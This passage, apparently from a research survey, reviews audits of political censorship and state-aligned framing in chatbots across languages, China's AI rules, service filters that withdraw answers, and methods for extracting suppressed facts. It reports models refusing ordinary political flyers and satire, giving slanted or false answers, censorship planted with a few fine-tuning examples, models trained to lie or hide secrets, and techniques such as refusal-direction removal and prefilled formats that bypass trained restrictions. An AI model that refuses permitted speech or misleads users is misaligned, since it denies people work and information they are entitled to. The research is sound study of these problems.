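| The judging model is biased | Human judges, and a panel of six models | Only GPT-3.5 had a full human audit |
| Post-training differs by language | None | All of it |

The use of language models as judges is probably the least serious of these problems. Waight and colleagues had three research assistants label a random sample of pairs and used a statistical method to correct the judges' errors. The correction barely changed the estimates. They also showed each pair to the judge in both languages, so a preference for text in one language would not favour either answer.

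The original audit sent refusals to the judge like any other response. A refusal usually loses to a real answer, so a model that refused more often in English would have seemed to favour China in Chinese. The newer audits drop every question that a model refused in either language, and the gap remains. In *Model Audit*, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of questions in at least one language, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5 in *Cross-National Audit* on questions covering 37 countries.

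Excluding refusals from an audit still leaves answers that omit something important. Lijffijt and De Bie (2025) call refusals "hard censorship" and selective omissions "soft censorship". They tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia for both, using responses about political figures in six languages. They found some censorship in all 14 models, mostly suited to the developer's home audience. This suggests that developers' choices matter as well as the language of the training text.

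Cultural difference is a more serious objection, as it was in the comparison of Baidu Baike with Wikipedia. Ordinary nouns can't test for this, because people in Beijing and Taipei don't disagree about everyday objects. A better control would use subjects that divide the two populations but that nobody censors, such as sporting rivalries.

In the study of 37 countries, answers about countries with free media mostly weren't more favourable in the national language than in English. This is some evidence against the explanation that people everywhere write fondly about their own governments, which would make Norwegian answers about Norway, for example, more favourable than English ones. Waight and colleagues also asked about the United States and China in the same national languages. The link between media freedom and how favourable the answers were did not appear for those questions, so a generally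 warmer tone in some languages can't explain it.

English-language coverage might also be unusually harsh about repressive governments, since foreign reporters and human rights groups write much of it. An ordinary text in Turkmen could then look favourable by comparison. The researchers got similar results when they compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. The Chinese comparison is the stronger evidence against this explanation, because Chinese coverage of such governments is presumably gentler.

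Countries with free media also tend to be richer and more democratic, and to have more online text per speaker. With only 37 countries, separating the effects of these factors from the effect of press freedom is difficult.

Neither research team could control for post-training. Developers may have worked harder on political balance in English than in other languages, or the people who rated answers in Chinese may have preferred a gentler tone. A model might also adjust its answers to suit the likely readers of each language. The training experiment with scripted news shows that state text can cause a similar gap in a small model, but it can't show how much of the gap in GPT-5.5 comes from such text. Asking a base model the same questions in both languages would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders access to the base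 models behind their main chatbots, but Meta has released some of its own.

### Refusing to criticise leaders

Some political differences appear even when every question is in English. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), researchers gave ten models seven kinds of request in March 2026, including requests for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about a leader, office or government. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta's Llama was one of the models.

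The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). On average, the models refused to write 34% of the flyers and limericks about the first group and 14% of those about the second. The average hides large differences between models:

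| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but refused all five against Xi Jinping, sometimes explaining that it didn't criticise political leaders at all. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused a request made from Australia. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are not reliable accounts of why a model refused.

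These refusals don't seem to come from admiration for those governments. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi, but whenever it answered a question about whether to support the authorities in a restrictive place, it advised against doing so, usually on human rights grounds. Across all the models, answers were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones. The models were also more likely to advise against joining protests in restrictive places than in permissive ones, often because of the danger to the protester.

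This looks more like caution from post-training than a belief learned from state media. The researchers had switched off the additional safety filters on the cloud platforms they used, so those filters weren't responsible. But the Board says it can't determine the cause, which could be the training data, the developers' deliberate restrictions or both.

A rule about obeying local law wouldn't fully explain the pattern either. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan, which protects political speech, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro wrote every flyer requested against President Erdoğan of Turkey. The models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems, which they could have learned from ordinary news coverage.

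A chatbot's caution can also vary with the language of the question. Ahmed and colleagues cite an audit by Urman and Makhortykh, who asked chatbots about the Russian government in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Google's chatbot followed Russia's known information controls more closely when the question was in Russian. Such a gap between languages could come largely from a company's safety rules.

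### Chatbots that search the web

A chatbot with web search can also repeat state media that it never trained on. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, explains that this happens easily because chatbots try to send users to pages they can open, and state media are easier to open than many Western newspapers. The source a user sees also depends on the chatbot's search engine. Claude uses Brave's and Gemini uses Google's.

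Search results, rather than a model's weights, can cause its answers to differ between languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran an audit of false claims in which answers in Mandarin cited the Chinese sites of Russia's state outlet Sputnik nine times, while answers in English never cited Sputnik. An auditor who saw only the text of the answers might have blamed the training data.

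One remedy is to record a chatbot's sources along with its answers. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit using Persian questions about Iran, recorded who runs and funds each site that a chatbot cited. The 7.3% of citations that it could not classify were mostly to anonymous, recently registered Persian sites.

Another remedy is to test models without search. The original audits by Waight and colleagues probably did so, because OpenAI and Anthropic didn't yet offer web search through the interface that researchers use. Ahmed and colleagues also ran Llama 3.2 on their own computer, where neither search nor a company's outside filter could affect it. With prompts in Chinese, only the classifier test found signs of censorship bias, and it found them for ordinary nouns too. The only model whose weights they could test in isolation therefore provides little evidence of such bias,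 though it was also among the smallest.

### How often chatbots repeat Kremlin claims

A model can be more favourable to a government in one language than in another and still rarely repeat that government's false claims. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe their audit of Russian propaganda, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

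Fewer than 10% of answers to questions about stories the Kremlin was promoting agreed with its version, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it. The models sometimes cited sites in the Pravda network but cited reliable news sources far more often.

Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits exaggerated the problem because they used too few questions and relied on assessing answers by hand, which can't be done on a large scale. An auditor who asks only about known falsehoods, in wording that assumes they are true, will find more propaganda than most users see. The best model depended on the measure: Gemini didn't cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

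These results don't contradict those of Waight and colleagues, who compared pairs of answers to see which was more favourable. Greene and Shapiro counted how often answers agreed with particular narratives. An answer with no false statements can still be flattering because of what it emphasises or leaves out. Russia also wasn't among the 37 countries. But a gap in favourability doesn't measure how often users receive outright propaganda, and for Russian claims about Ukraine this seems to happen fairly rarely.

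Greene and Shapiro used the same approach to test answers about voting in the 2026 American election. Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. Nobody censors Spanish text about American polling places, so a model can perform quite differently in two languages for reasons other than censorship.

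## Audits of models built under Chinese regulation

The Chinese state can influence every stage of a model's development, because its rules cover the text developers train on, the answers their models give and the services they offer the public. If a Chinese chatbot won't discuss the killings of June 1989, its training corpus may have lacked the facts, post-training may have taught it not to state them, or a filter may have blocked the answer. Audits can partly distinguish these causes, and do so better for refusals than for false or slanted answers.

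### What the law requires

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. The social scientists Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, say these rules extend China's older system of internet censorship, in which companies police their own platforms and the government punishes those that don't. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Developers must ensure that their training data is lawful, screen for illegal content and retrain models to prevent it. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, they must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator,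 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets numerical requirements for these duties. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks, including banned political content, obscenity, discrimination and copyright infringement.

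| Stage | Requirement or suggested test |
|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Reject a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Filtering | Filter all training data, so that 96% of items checked by hand and 98% of those checked by software pass |
| Answers | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Refusals | Refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others |
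| Service | Screen what users type, and suspend service to repeat offenders |

The rule on sources can remove far more than the banned content, because a "source" may be a whole website. Suppose an English-language news site has 100,000 articles and 6,000 of them contain banned content. A developer who samples the site accurately must reject all 100,000. If the site had 200,000 articles, the same 6,000 would be 3% of the total, and the developer could filter them out and keep the rest. The rule is therefore most likely to exclude sites that write almost entirely about Chinese politics and human rights.

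The filtering test is less strict. A corpus of a billion documents could pass the software check with 20 million banned documents still in it, plus any the software failed to recognise. Those 20 million would cover many kinds of risk, but some could well describe events the government wants forgotten. Judging by the chess experiments, a censor may have to delete nearly all of a record to keep a model from learning it.

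CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies are competing fiercely. A companion standard covers training data. In a note to its translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET explains that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC teams have audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025, the CAC also ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". It reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for crawling the web, and that other companies had become more accurate at blocking sensitive political content.

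The number of approved services has grown quickly. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists 72 more for March and April, for a total of 868.

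### Refusals and false answers

The best-known comparison of Chinese and Western models is Pan and Xu's, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, each beginning "Please tell me about" and naming a person, event, law or organisation. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had suppressed on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site.

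The researchers asked four Chinese models and five American ones the questions, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. Seven of the models date from 2023, and the researchers added DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. To count refusals, they searched short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". This method matched human and AI judgements more than 90% of the time.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu found that BaiChuan refused most often on democracy movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and seldom on leaders or historical events. The other Chinese models followed a similar pattern.

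The Chinese models also gave more answers that missed the key facts entirely. These made up between 8% and 22% of responses, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. The ranges overlap, and BaiChuan was at the low end of its group, perhaps because it answered so few questions. Pan and Xu sort the failures into three kinds:

- **Refutation** disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist.
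- **Avoidance** leaves out the main point. An answer about internet censorship said that the government manages the internet according to law, but didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.
- **Fabrication** supplies something false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

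These failures may well have different causes. The reply about Wei sounds learned in post-training, since it states a rule about what counts as official. The description of Liu as a Japanese scientist looks more like a guess by a model trained on little or no text about him. Pan and Xu note that wrong answers can come from filtering or from gaps in the training data, and their accuracy scores can't be used to distinguish the two.

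### What the gap between languages can prove

Pan and Xu conclude that training data can't account for the whole gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. Their main argument compares refusals in Chinese and English. Chinese models refused only somewhat less in English, and the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If censorship had reached the Chinese models only through Chinese training text, they should have refused often in Chinese but answered about as freely as American models in English.

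The argument depends on Chinese developers having English text about China that is about as uncensored as what American developers have. That is doubtful under the current rules. Under the 2025 standard, developers should filter all their training data, and the 5% limit applies to English-language websites as well as Chinese ones. If a developer filtered every language equally, its model could censor about as much in English as in Chinese, even if the corpus were the only cause of the censorship. The standard is newer than the models Pan and Xu tested, but the 2023 Measures already made developers responsible for their data.

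The questions are also worded differently in the two languages. The question about 1989 is about basic information on the "June Fourth incident" in Chinese, but about the "protests and massacre" in English. The Chinese question about the Great Famine uses the official phrase "three years of difficulty". If blunter wording provokes more refusals, these differences would have raised the English refusal rate and made the gap between the languages look smaller than it is.

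The second test used 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the law against domestic violence and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these far less often, which is good evidence that they weren't just worse at answering questions. But the difference could still come from censored training data. Censors delete far more text about forbidden subjects than about domestic violence law, so a censored corpus would also mainly affect answers to the sensitive questions.

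The wording of the refusals also suggests that the corpus didn't cause most of them. A base model only continues text, so polite refusals in the voice of an AI assistant most likely come from post-training or a filter. Some of the phrases Pan and Xu counted, such as "I do not know", could reflect real ignorance, but ignorance probably doesn't explain why a model would refuse 60% of questions about well-documented people and events. Their conclusion therefore seems right for refusals. But they compared languages only for refusals, so the comparison doesn't show how much the corpus contributed to the false answers.

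Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study, which observed models at particular times, can't prove that regulation caused the differences. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models from before the Measures took effect, refused least, but they note that its academic origins could also explain this. They didn't test how wording affected the answers. They also used programming interfaces rather than the apps most people use, where manual tests showed that a service could delete a whole conversation.

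Newer audits that measured official framing instead of refusals found much larger differences between languages. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that take both images and text. Seven were Chinese. The researchers showed them 200 politically relevant images, and for some subjects also asked about them by name. Two language models then judged whether each of the 21,708 answers advanced the Chinese government's official account, a behaviour the researchers call "state-aligned framing". By the main judge's count, the rates were:

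| | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Official framing, Chinese models | 18.7% | 7.1% |
| Official framing, other models | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Refusals, Chinese models | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Refusals, other models | 1.0% | 3.6% |

Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese, whereas official framing was about three times as common. Refusals may come from training or filters that cover every language, while framing may depend more on the text in the prompt's language that a model was trained on. The results for the two non-Chinese models support this reading, because their developers, Meta and the French company Mistral, had no obvious reason to train them to be loyal to Beijing. But post-training may differ by language in both the Chinese and Western models, and Yang and colleagues accept that a difference between languages can't separate the two causes.

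The size of the gap between Chinese and other models is also uncertain. The ratio was 3.2 to 1 according to one judge and 1.6 to 1 according to the other. With only two non-Chinese models, the gap wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Censorship in downloadable weights

Researchers can exclude a company's filters by testing a model whose weights they can download. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, which normally writes out its reasoning before answering. They gathered questions about sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, removed any that three American models treated as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored in English.

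In 97.3% of these cases, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the other 2.7% it simply refused. Asked for the history behind Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China "since ancient times". Answering without reasoning suggests that R1 had learned a fixed response to a type of question, because if it were ignorant of the subject, it would probably have reasoned its way to a poor answer.

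The researchers then gave the same questions to related models:

| Model | Censored answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, in English | 100%, by selection |
| DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, in Korean | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, in Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, in English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models trained on R1's outputs | 0.15% to 0.3% |

The comparison with V3 is the best evidence here that post-training matters, because DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, with the same pretraining. The questions exaggerate the contrast, since the researchers chose them for R1's failures and any other model would look better on them. But on 2,880 new questions spread evenly across 96 sensitive categories, R1 censored every question in 66 categories and two-thirds of the questions in the least affected one, the Great Leap Forward.

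The percentages for other languages have the same bias. English is at 100% only because the researchers selected the questions in English, so the percentages can't show whether R1 is more censored in English or in Chinese.

Casademunt and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on R1's outputs told fewer falsehoods than R1. The low rates in the smaller models help to explain this, since DeepSeek apparently included very few censored answers among the roughly 800,000 examples it used to train them. But Naseh and colleagues counted only stock answers and refusals, and a model could avoid both while still telling falsehoods.

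The researchers also measured how little training it takes to add censorship. They added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. Ten censored answers made the model censor 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and 30 raised this to 95.5%. Ten copies of a fixed refusal, each attached to a different question, raised it to 98.5%. Scores in mathematics and science changed little. Qwen is itself a Chinese model, so it may have learned to censor more readily than another model would. Even so, 30 examples is far fewer than the thousands of documents needed to implant a false belief about cakes. For a developer who only wants a model to stay silent on a subject, post-training takes far less work than cleaning a corpus.

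This kind of training also affects answers to questions that nobody meant to censor. The model trained on answers about Taiwan began to censor other Chinese political subjects, and it sometimes skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, found what may be the same effect in newer models. It tested four Chinese models with 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 first discussed Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. Censorship of the corpus is a poor explanation for this, because Chinese censors have little reason to delete accounts of Australian foreign policy.

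On the ten most affected topics, official Chinese positions replaced a substantial part of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. GLM-5's rate rose from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's stayed at about 14%. CEIAS asked each question only once, used Claude to score the answers, and reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts. Some of those hosts may add their own instructions.

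### Reasoning that mentions a subject and answers that don't

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* examines R1 through DeepSeek's own interface. The researchers took 646 topics from an archive of articles that censors had deleted and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. Twelve topics (1.9%) produced no answer. Four returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter, and eight returned blank responses.

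For 72 topics (about 11%), words from the topic appeared in R1's reasoning but none appeared in its answer. This never happened with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the storming of the US Capitol. It happened most often with legal institutions, politics and historical events.

These cases show that the answer moved away from the subject, but not necessarily that R1 withheld facts. The topic words were already in the question, so their appearance in the reasoning shows only that R1 processed the question. An answer could also score zero while discussing the subject in different words.

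To find out what R1 might otherwise have said, the researchers gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and had V3 write an answer. V3's answers more often included words such as "objective" and "transparency", while R1's actual answers more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*. But two models can differ in style for many reasons, and V3 is partly censored itself, so its answers aren't a reliable baseline. The researchers leave open whether the corpus, post-training or a filter caused the differences.

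The two studies of R1 found different patterns of censorship, so a model can evidently censor in more than one way. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 usually skipped its reasoning when it censored, but in this study it wrote some reasoning for every topic that got an answer. The studies used different questions and languages, and DeepSeek's own service may have run R1 with different settings or instructions.

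### Filters that withdraw an answer

Many people use Chinese models through a website, where filters can act before, during and after the model writes. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, examined five such services by recording the data sent between the company's server and the user's browser. In March 2025, they entered 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. The table gives the share of questions that a service blocked at least once.

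| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Filters on questions were highly consistent. Four of the services always blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?", asked in both Chinese scripts, before the model could write anything. Filters on answers were much less predictable, because a model phrases its answer differently each time. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked an answer to a question, only 29 recurred in all five attempts.

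Some services sent most of an answer to the user's computer and then withdrew it. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a correct reply naming Xi Jinping, and the page then replaced it with a content warning. For Qwen and DeepSeek, the withdrawn answers were nearly as long as ordinary ones. In such cases, the filter blocked answers that post-training had not stopped the model from giving. The model may not have learned every fact in a withdrawn answer, because web search was switched on and the facts could have come from a search result.

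In most services, filtering also differed only slightly between languages, so a small language gap in an audit of refusals could come from filtering as easily as from post-training. But when asked in English, Qwen blocked two questions about disputed territory that it usually answered in full in Chinese.

Users often can't tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model. Doubao sometimes cut off an answer and inserted "Sorry, I can't answer your question" as though the model had written it. DeepSeek's page gave no warning when it blocked a question, so the researchers had to inspect the network traffic to distinguish the block from an ordinary refusal. An audit based only on the displayed text would have counted both as refusals by the model.

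Ablove and colleagues left out refusals and slanted answers from the model itself. A company whose post-training works well has less for its filters to catch, so the small number of blocks on Doubao doesn't show that it is the freest of the five.

### From refusing to reframing

Yang and colleagues used models with published weights, so company filters are an unlikely explanation for their results. Four of their models came from successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen, which let them compare one developer's models over time.

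| Generation | Refusals | Official framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Refusals fell overall, but official framing rose nearly sevenfold and answers became about four times as long. One answer from a Chinese model described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". Another answer called a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre.

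Yang and colleagues think post-training is the most likely cause, since refusals fell and official framing rose as the models became more capable. But the rise isn't statistically significant with only four generations, and the models also differed in size and design. Better recognition could explain part of the rise, because a model has to recognise a political scene, rather than just see "a man in front of vehicles", before it can repeat the official story about it. When the researchers named a subject in text instead of showing it, official framing rose from 9.8% to 36.5%, which suggests recognition matters a great deal.

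China's technical standard may also encourage the change. It tells developers to test their models on at least 500 questions that the models should not refuse, including questions about China's political system, image, ethnic groups and history. According to CEIAS, a model may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. To pass both this test and the one on banned content, a model has to answer questions about Chinese politics in an approved way. This gives developers a clear incentive, but no study has shown that it is why Qwen changed.

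Reframing is harder for users to notice than a refusal. Users who are refused can tell that the question is sensitive and look elsewhere, but a fluent answer about a training centre seems complete unless they already know about the detention camps. People who asked because they didn't know are therefore the most likely to believe it.

False descriptions are harder for auditors to detect than refusals, which contain standard phrases that software can find. In Yang and colleagues' data, a search for refusal phrases found 73% of explicit refusals but only 4.6% of the answers with official framing. Missing facts aren't a reliable sign either, since about 85% of all answers failed the accuracy test, mostly because a plain description of a photograph leaves out its history.

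Human judges also disagree about framing. Three experts labelled 200 of the answers, and their agreement was 0.97 for refusals but only 0.39 for official framing, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two AI judges caught fewer than half of the answers that most of the experts considered slanted, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the tables. Official framing more than quadrupled over the first three generations of Qwen, but an auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that censorship was disappearing.

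## Getting suppressed facts out of censored models

If a chatbot calls a detention camp a training centre, the truth may be suppressed in the model or absent from it. One test is to try to elicit the facts without telling the model anything about the subject. Casademunt and colleagues did this with five Chinese models and recovered most of the facts they were looking for. They also tested whether a censored model can detect falsehoods in its own answers.

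### Real censorship and artificial secrets

Researchers who study hidden knowledge in language models usually train the models to hide it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. The second answered as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. The third followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction was.

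This approach lets the researchers measure how often an auditor finds the secret, because they already know it. In their tests the auditor was a smaller language model. Two methods uncovered the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time: writing the beginning of the model's reply for it, and getting the model to write the user's side of the conversation. Neither worked well for the secret word. Reading the model's internal activations also helped, but less.

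But an artificial secret can be easy to find because of how the researchers planted it. In an earlier draft of the same study, the training data for the secret-word models contained no unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made methods that read activations look unrealistically good. The researchers then added ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related text.

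Such a model may not believe what it is supposed to be hiding. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave the gender models new tasks in which the user's gender mattered, such as translating into a language with gendered verb forms. The model trained to treat the user as female still assumed a male user 23% of the time. They also surveyed seven families of models trained to lie or keep secrets, and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are meant to lie about. When a lie detector fails on such a model, the model may not have been lying.

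Censored commercial models avoid some of these problems because their developers trained them as products rather than for an experiment. They are probably closer to the models an auditor would encounter in practice. But outsiders don't know which facts these models learned, so Casademunt and colleagues first had to write an answer key.

### Ninety questions and their answer key

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Tibet, Covid-19, the Great Leap Forward and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, answered each of the 960 questions five times. GPT-4.1 then scored false answers 0, refusals 50 and correct answers 100. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, limiting the number per subject. They used ten to adjust their methods and 90 for the final test.

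This scoring favours questions the model answers falsely over questions it refuses. A question it always refused would average 50, while one it answered falsely four times and correctly once would average 20. Casademunt and colleagues chose this scoring because they wanted questions that draw a mixture of true and false answers. They expected that disabling the model's refusals would be enough to solve a test made up of questions it always refused.

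To make the answer key, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, answer each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 broke the answers into single claims, and the researchers merged near-duplicates and dropped any claim that appeared fewer than three times. Gemini 3 Flash then checked the claims. This left more than 1,500 facts, about 17 per question. For a question about why the dissident Liu Xiaobo was detained in 2008, the facts include his role in drafting the democracy manifesto Charter 08 and the charge of "inciting subversion of state power".

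In the test, each model answered every question ten times, and Gemini 3 Flash recorded whether an answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. The researchers scored the results in two ways:

- **Single answers.** They averaged over separate answers, as a user who asks once would see them. They also gave each answer an "honesty score" from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.
- **Pooled answers.** They combined all ten answers, as a persistent investigator might. A fact counted as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it, so a single mention was enough if no answer contradicted it.

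The name "honesty score" is a little misleading. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by whether a model's answer under pressure matches its beliefs, and measures accuracy separately. A model that repeated a falsehood it believed would be honest by that definition but get a low honesty score here.

### Which methods recovered the facts

Casademunt and colleagues compared several families of methods:

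- **Instructions** told the model to be truthful or neutral.
- **A changed format** had the model continue a plain document, as a base model does, instead of replying in a chat.
- **Examples in context** placed 16 of the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive one.
- **Honesty fine-tuning** briefly trained the model on conversations in which an assistant says whether its previous answer was honest. None of them concerned the censored subjects.
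- **Steering** shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with true statements.
- **Refusal removal** deleted from the weights a direction associated with refusing harmful requests.

The table gives the shares of facts recovered and contradicted in the pooled answers. Qwen3-VL-8B is a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, that also accepts images as input.

| Method | Qwen3-32B, recovered | Qwen3-32B, contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B, recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B, contradicted |
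|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Instructions | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Steering | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Refusal removal | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Examples in context | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Changed format | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

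Honesty fine-tuning had the largest effect on the smaller model, raising recovery from 26.5% to 73.2%. On the larger model, it did barely better than instructions, and four other methods nearly tied for first. The researchers chose the settings for each method using only ten questions, so small differences between methods mean little.

Instructions could even backfire. When told to act as a neutral source, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 35% of the questions, compared with 18% without the instruction.

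Repeated questioning helped a lot by itself. A single answer from Qwen3-32B stated 45% of the facts on average, while ten ordinary answers together stated 69%. Repetition is less useful to an investigator who doesn't already know the facts. For 43.8% of the facts, ten ordinary answers from Qwen3-VL-8B contradicted the fact more often than they stated it, so an investigator who believed the majority would have picked up more falsehoods than facts.

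Two results support the researchers' doubts about artificial secrets. Getting a model to write the user's side of the conversation had been one of Cywiński and colleagues' best methods for uncovering artificial secrets, but on Qwen3-32B it lowered recovery to 53.6%, well below ordinary questioning. The model usually finished the user's message and then wrote another censored answer. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into interpretable features, had also helped with artificial secrets, but on the censored models most of the features only reflected words already in the text.

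### Larger models

The researchers then tried two of the best methods on three much larger models whose weights are public. The table gives the share of facts recovered from pooled answers.

| Model | No method | Changed format | Examples in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

All three models stated fewer of the facts by default than Qwen3-32B did, even though the researchers had picked the questions because Qwen3-32B answered them badly. Changing the format cut the share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that contained a falsehood from 37.6% to 5.6%, close to GPT-4.1-mini's 3.9%. These results could mean that the censorship training in these models is fairly weak, as Casademunt and colleagues suggest, or that such methods will keep working as models improve.

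When the prompt contained examples, R1's reasoning often included a remark that the user had been asking all sorts of factual questions. A question about Tibetan schools may look like ordinary curiosity when it follows questions about health myths and internet history.

With the changed format, R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 often went on to list other censored questions, along with the official answers and more accurate ones. An auditor could use such a list to decide what to ask next. But the list isn't a record of the model's own censorship training, because the model could have learned what China censors from foreign news reports.

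The Chinese model families GLM, MiMo and Kimi scored well on the same questions without any special method. However, CEIAS found official Chinese positions in answers from GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 about other countries.

### Why the facts were suppressed and not absent

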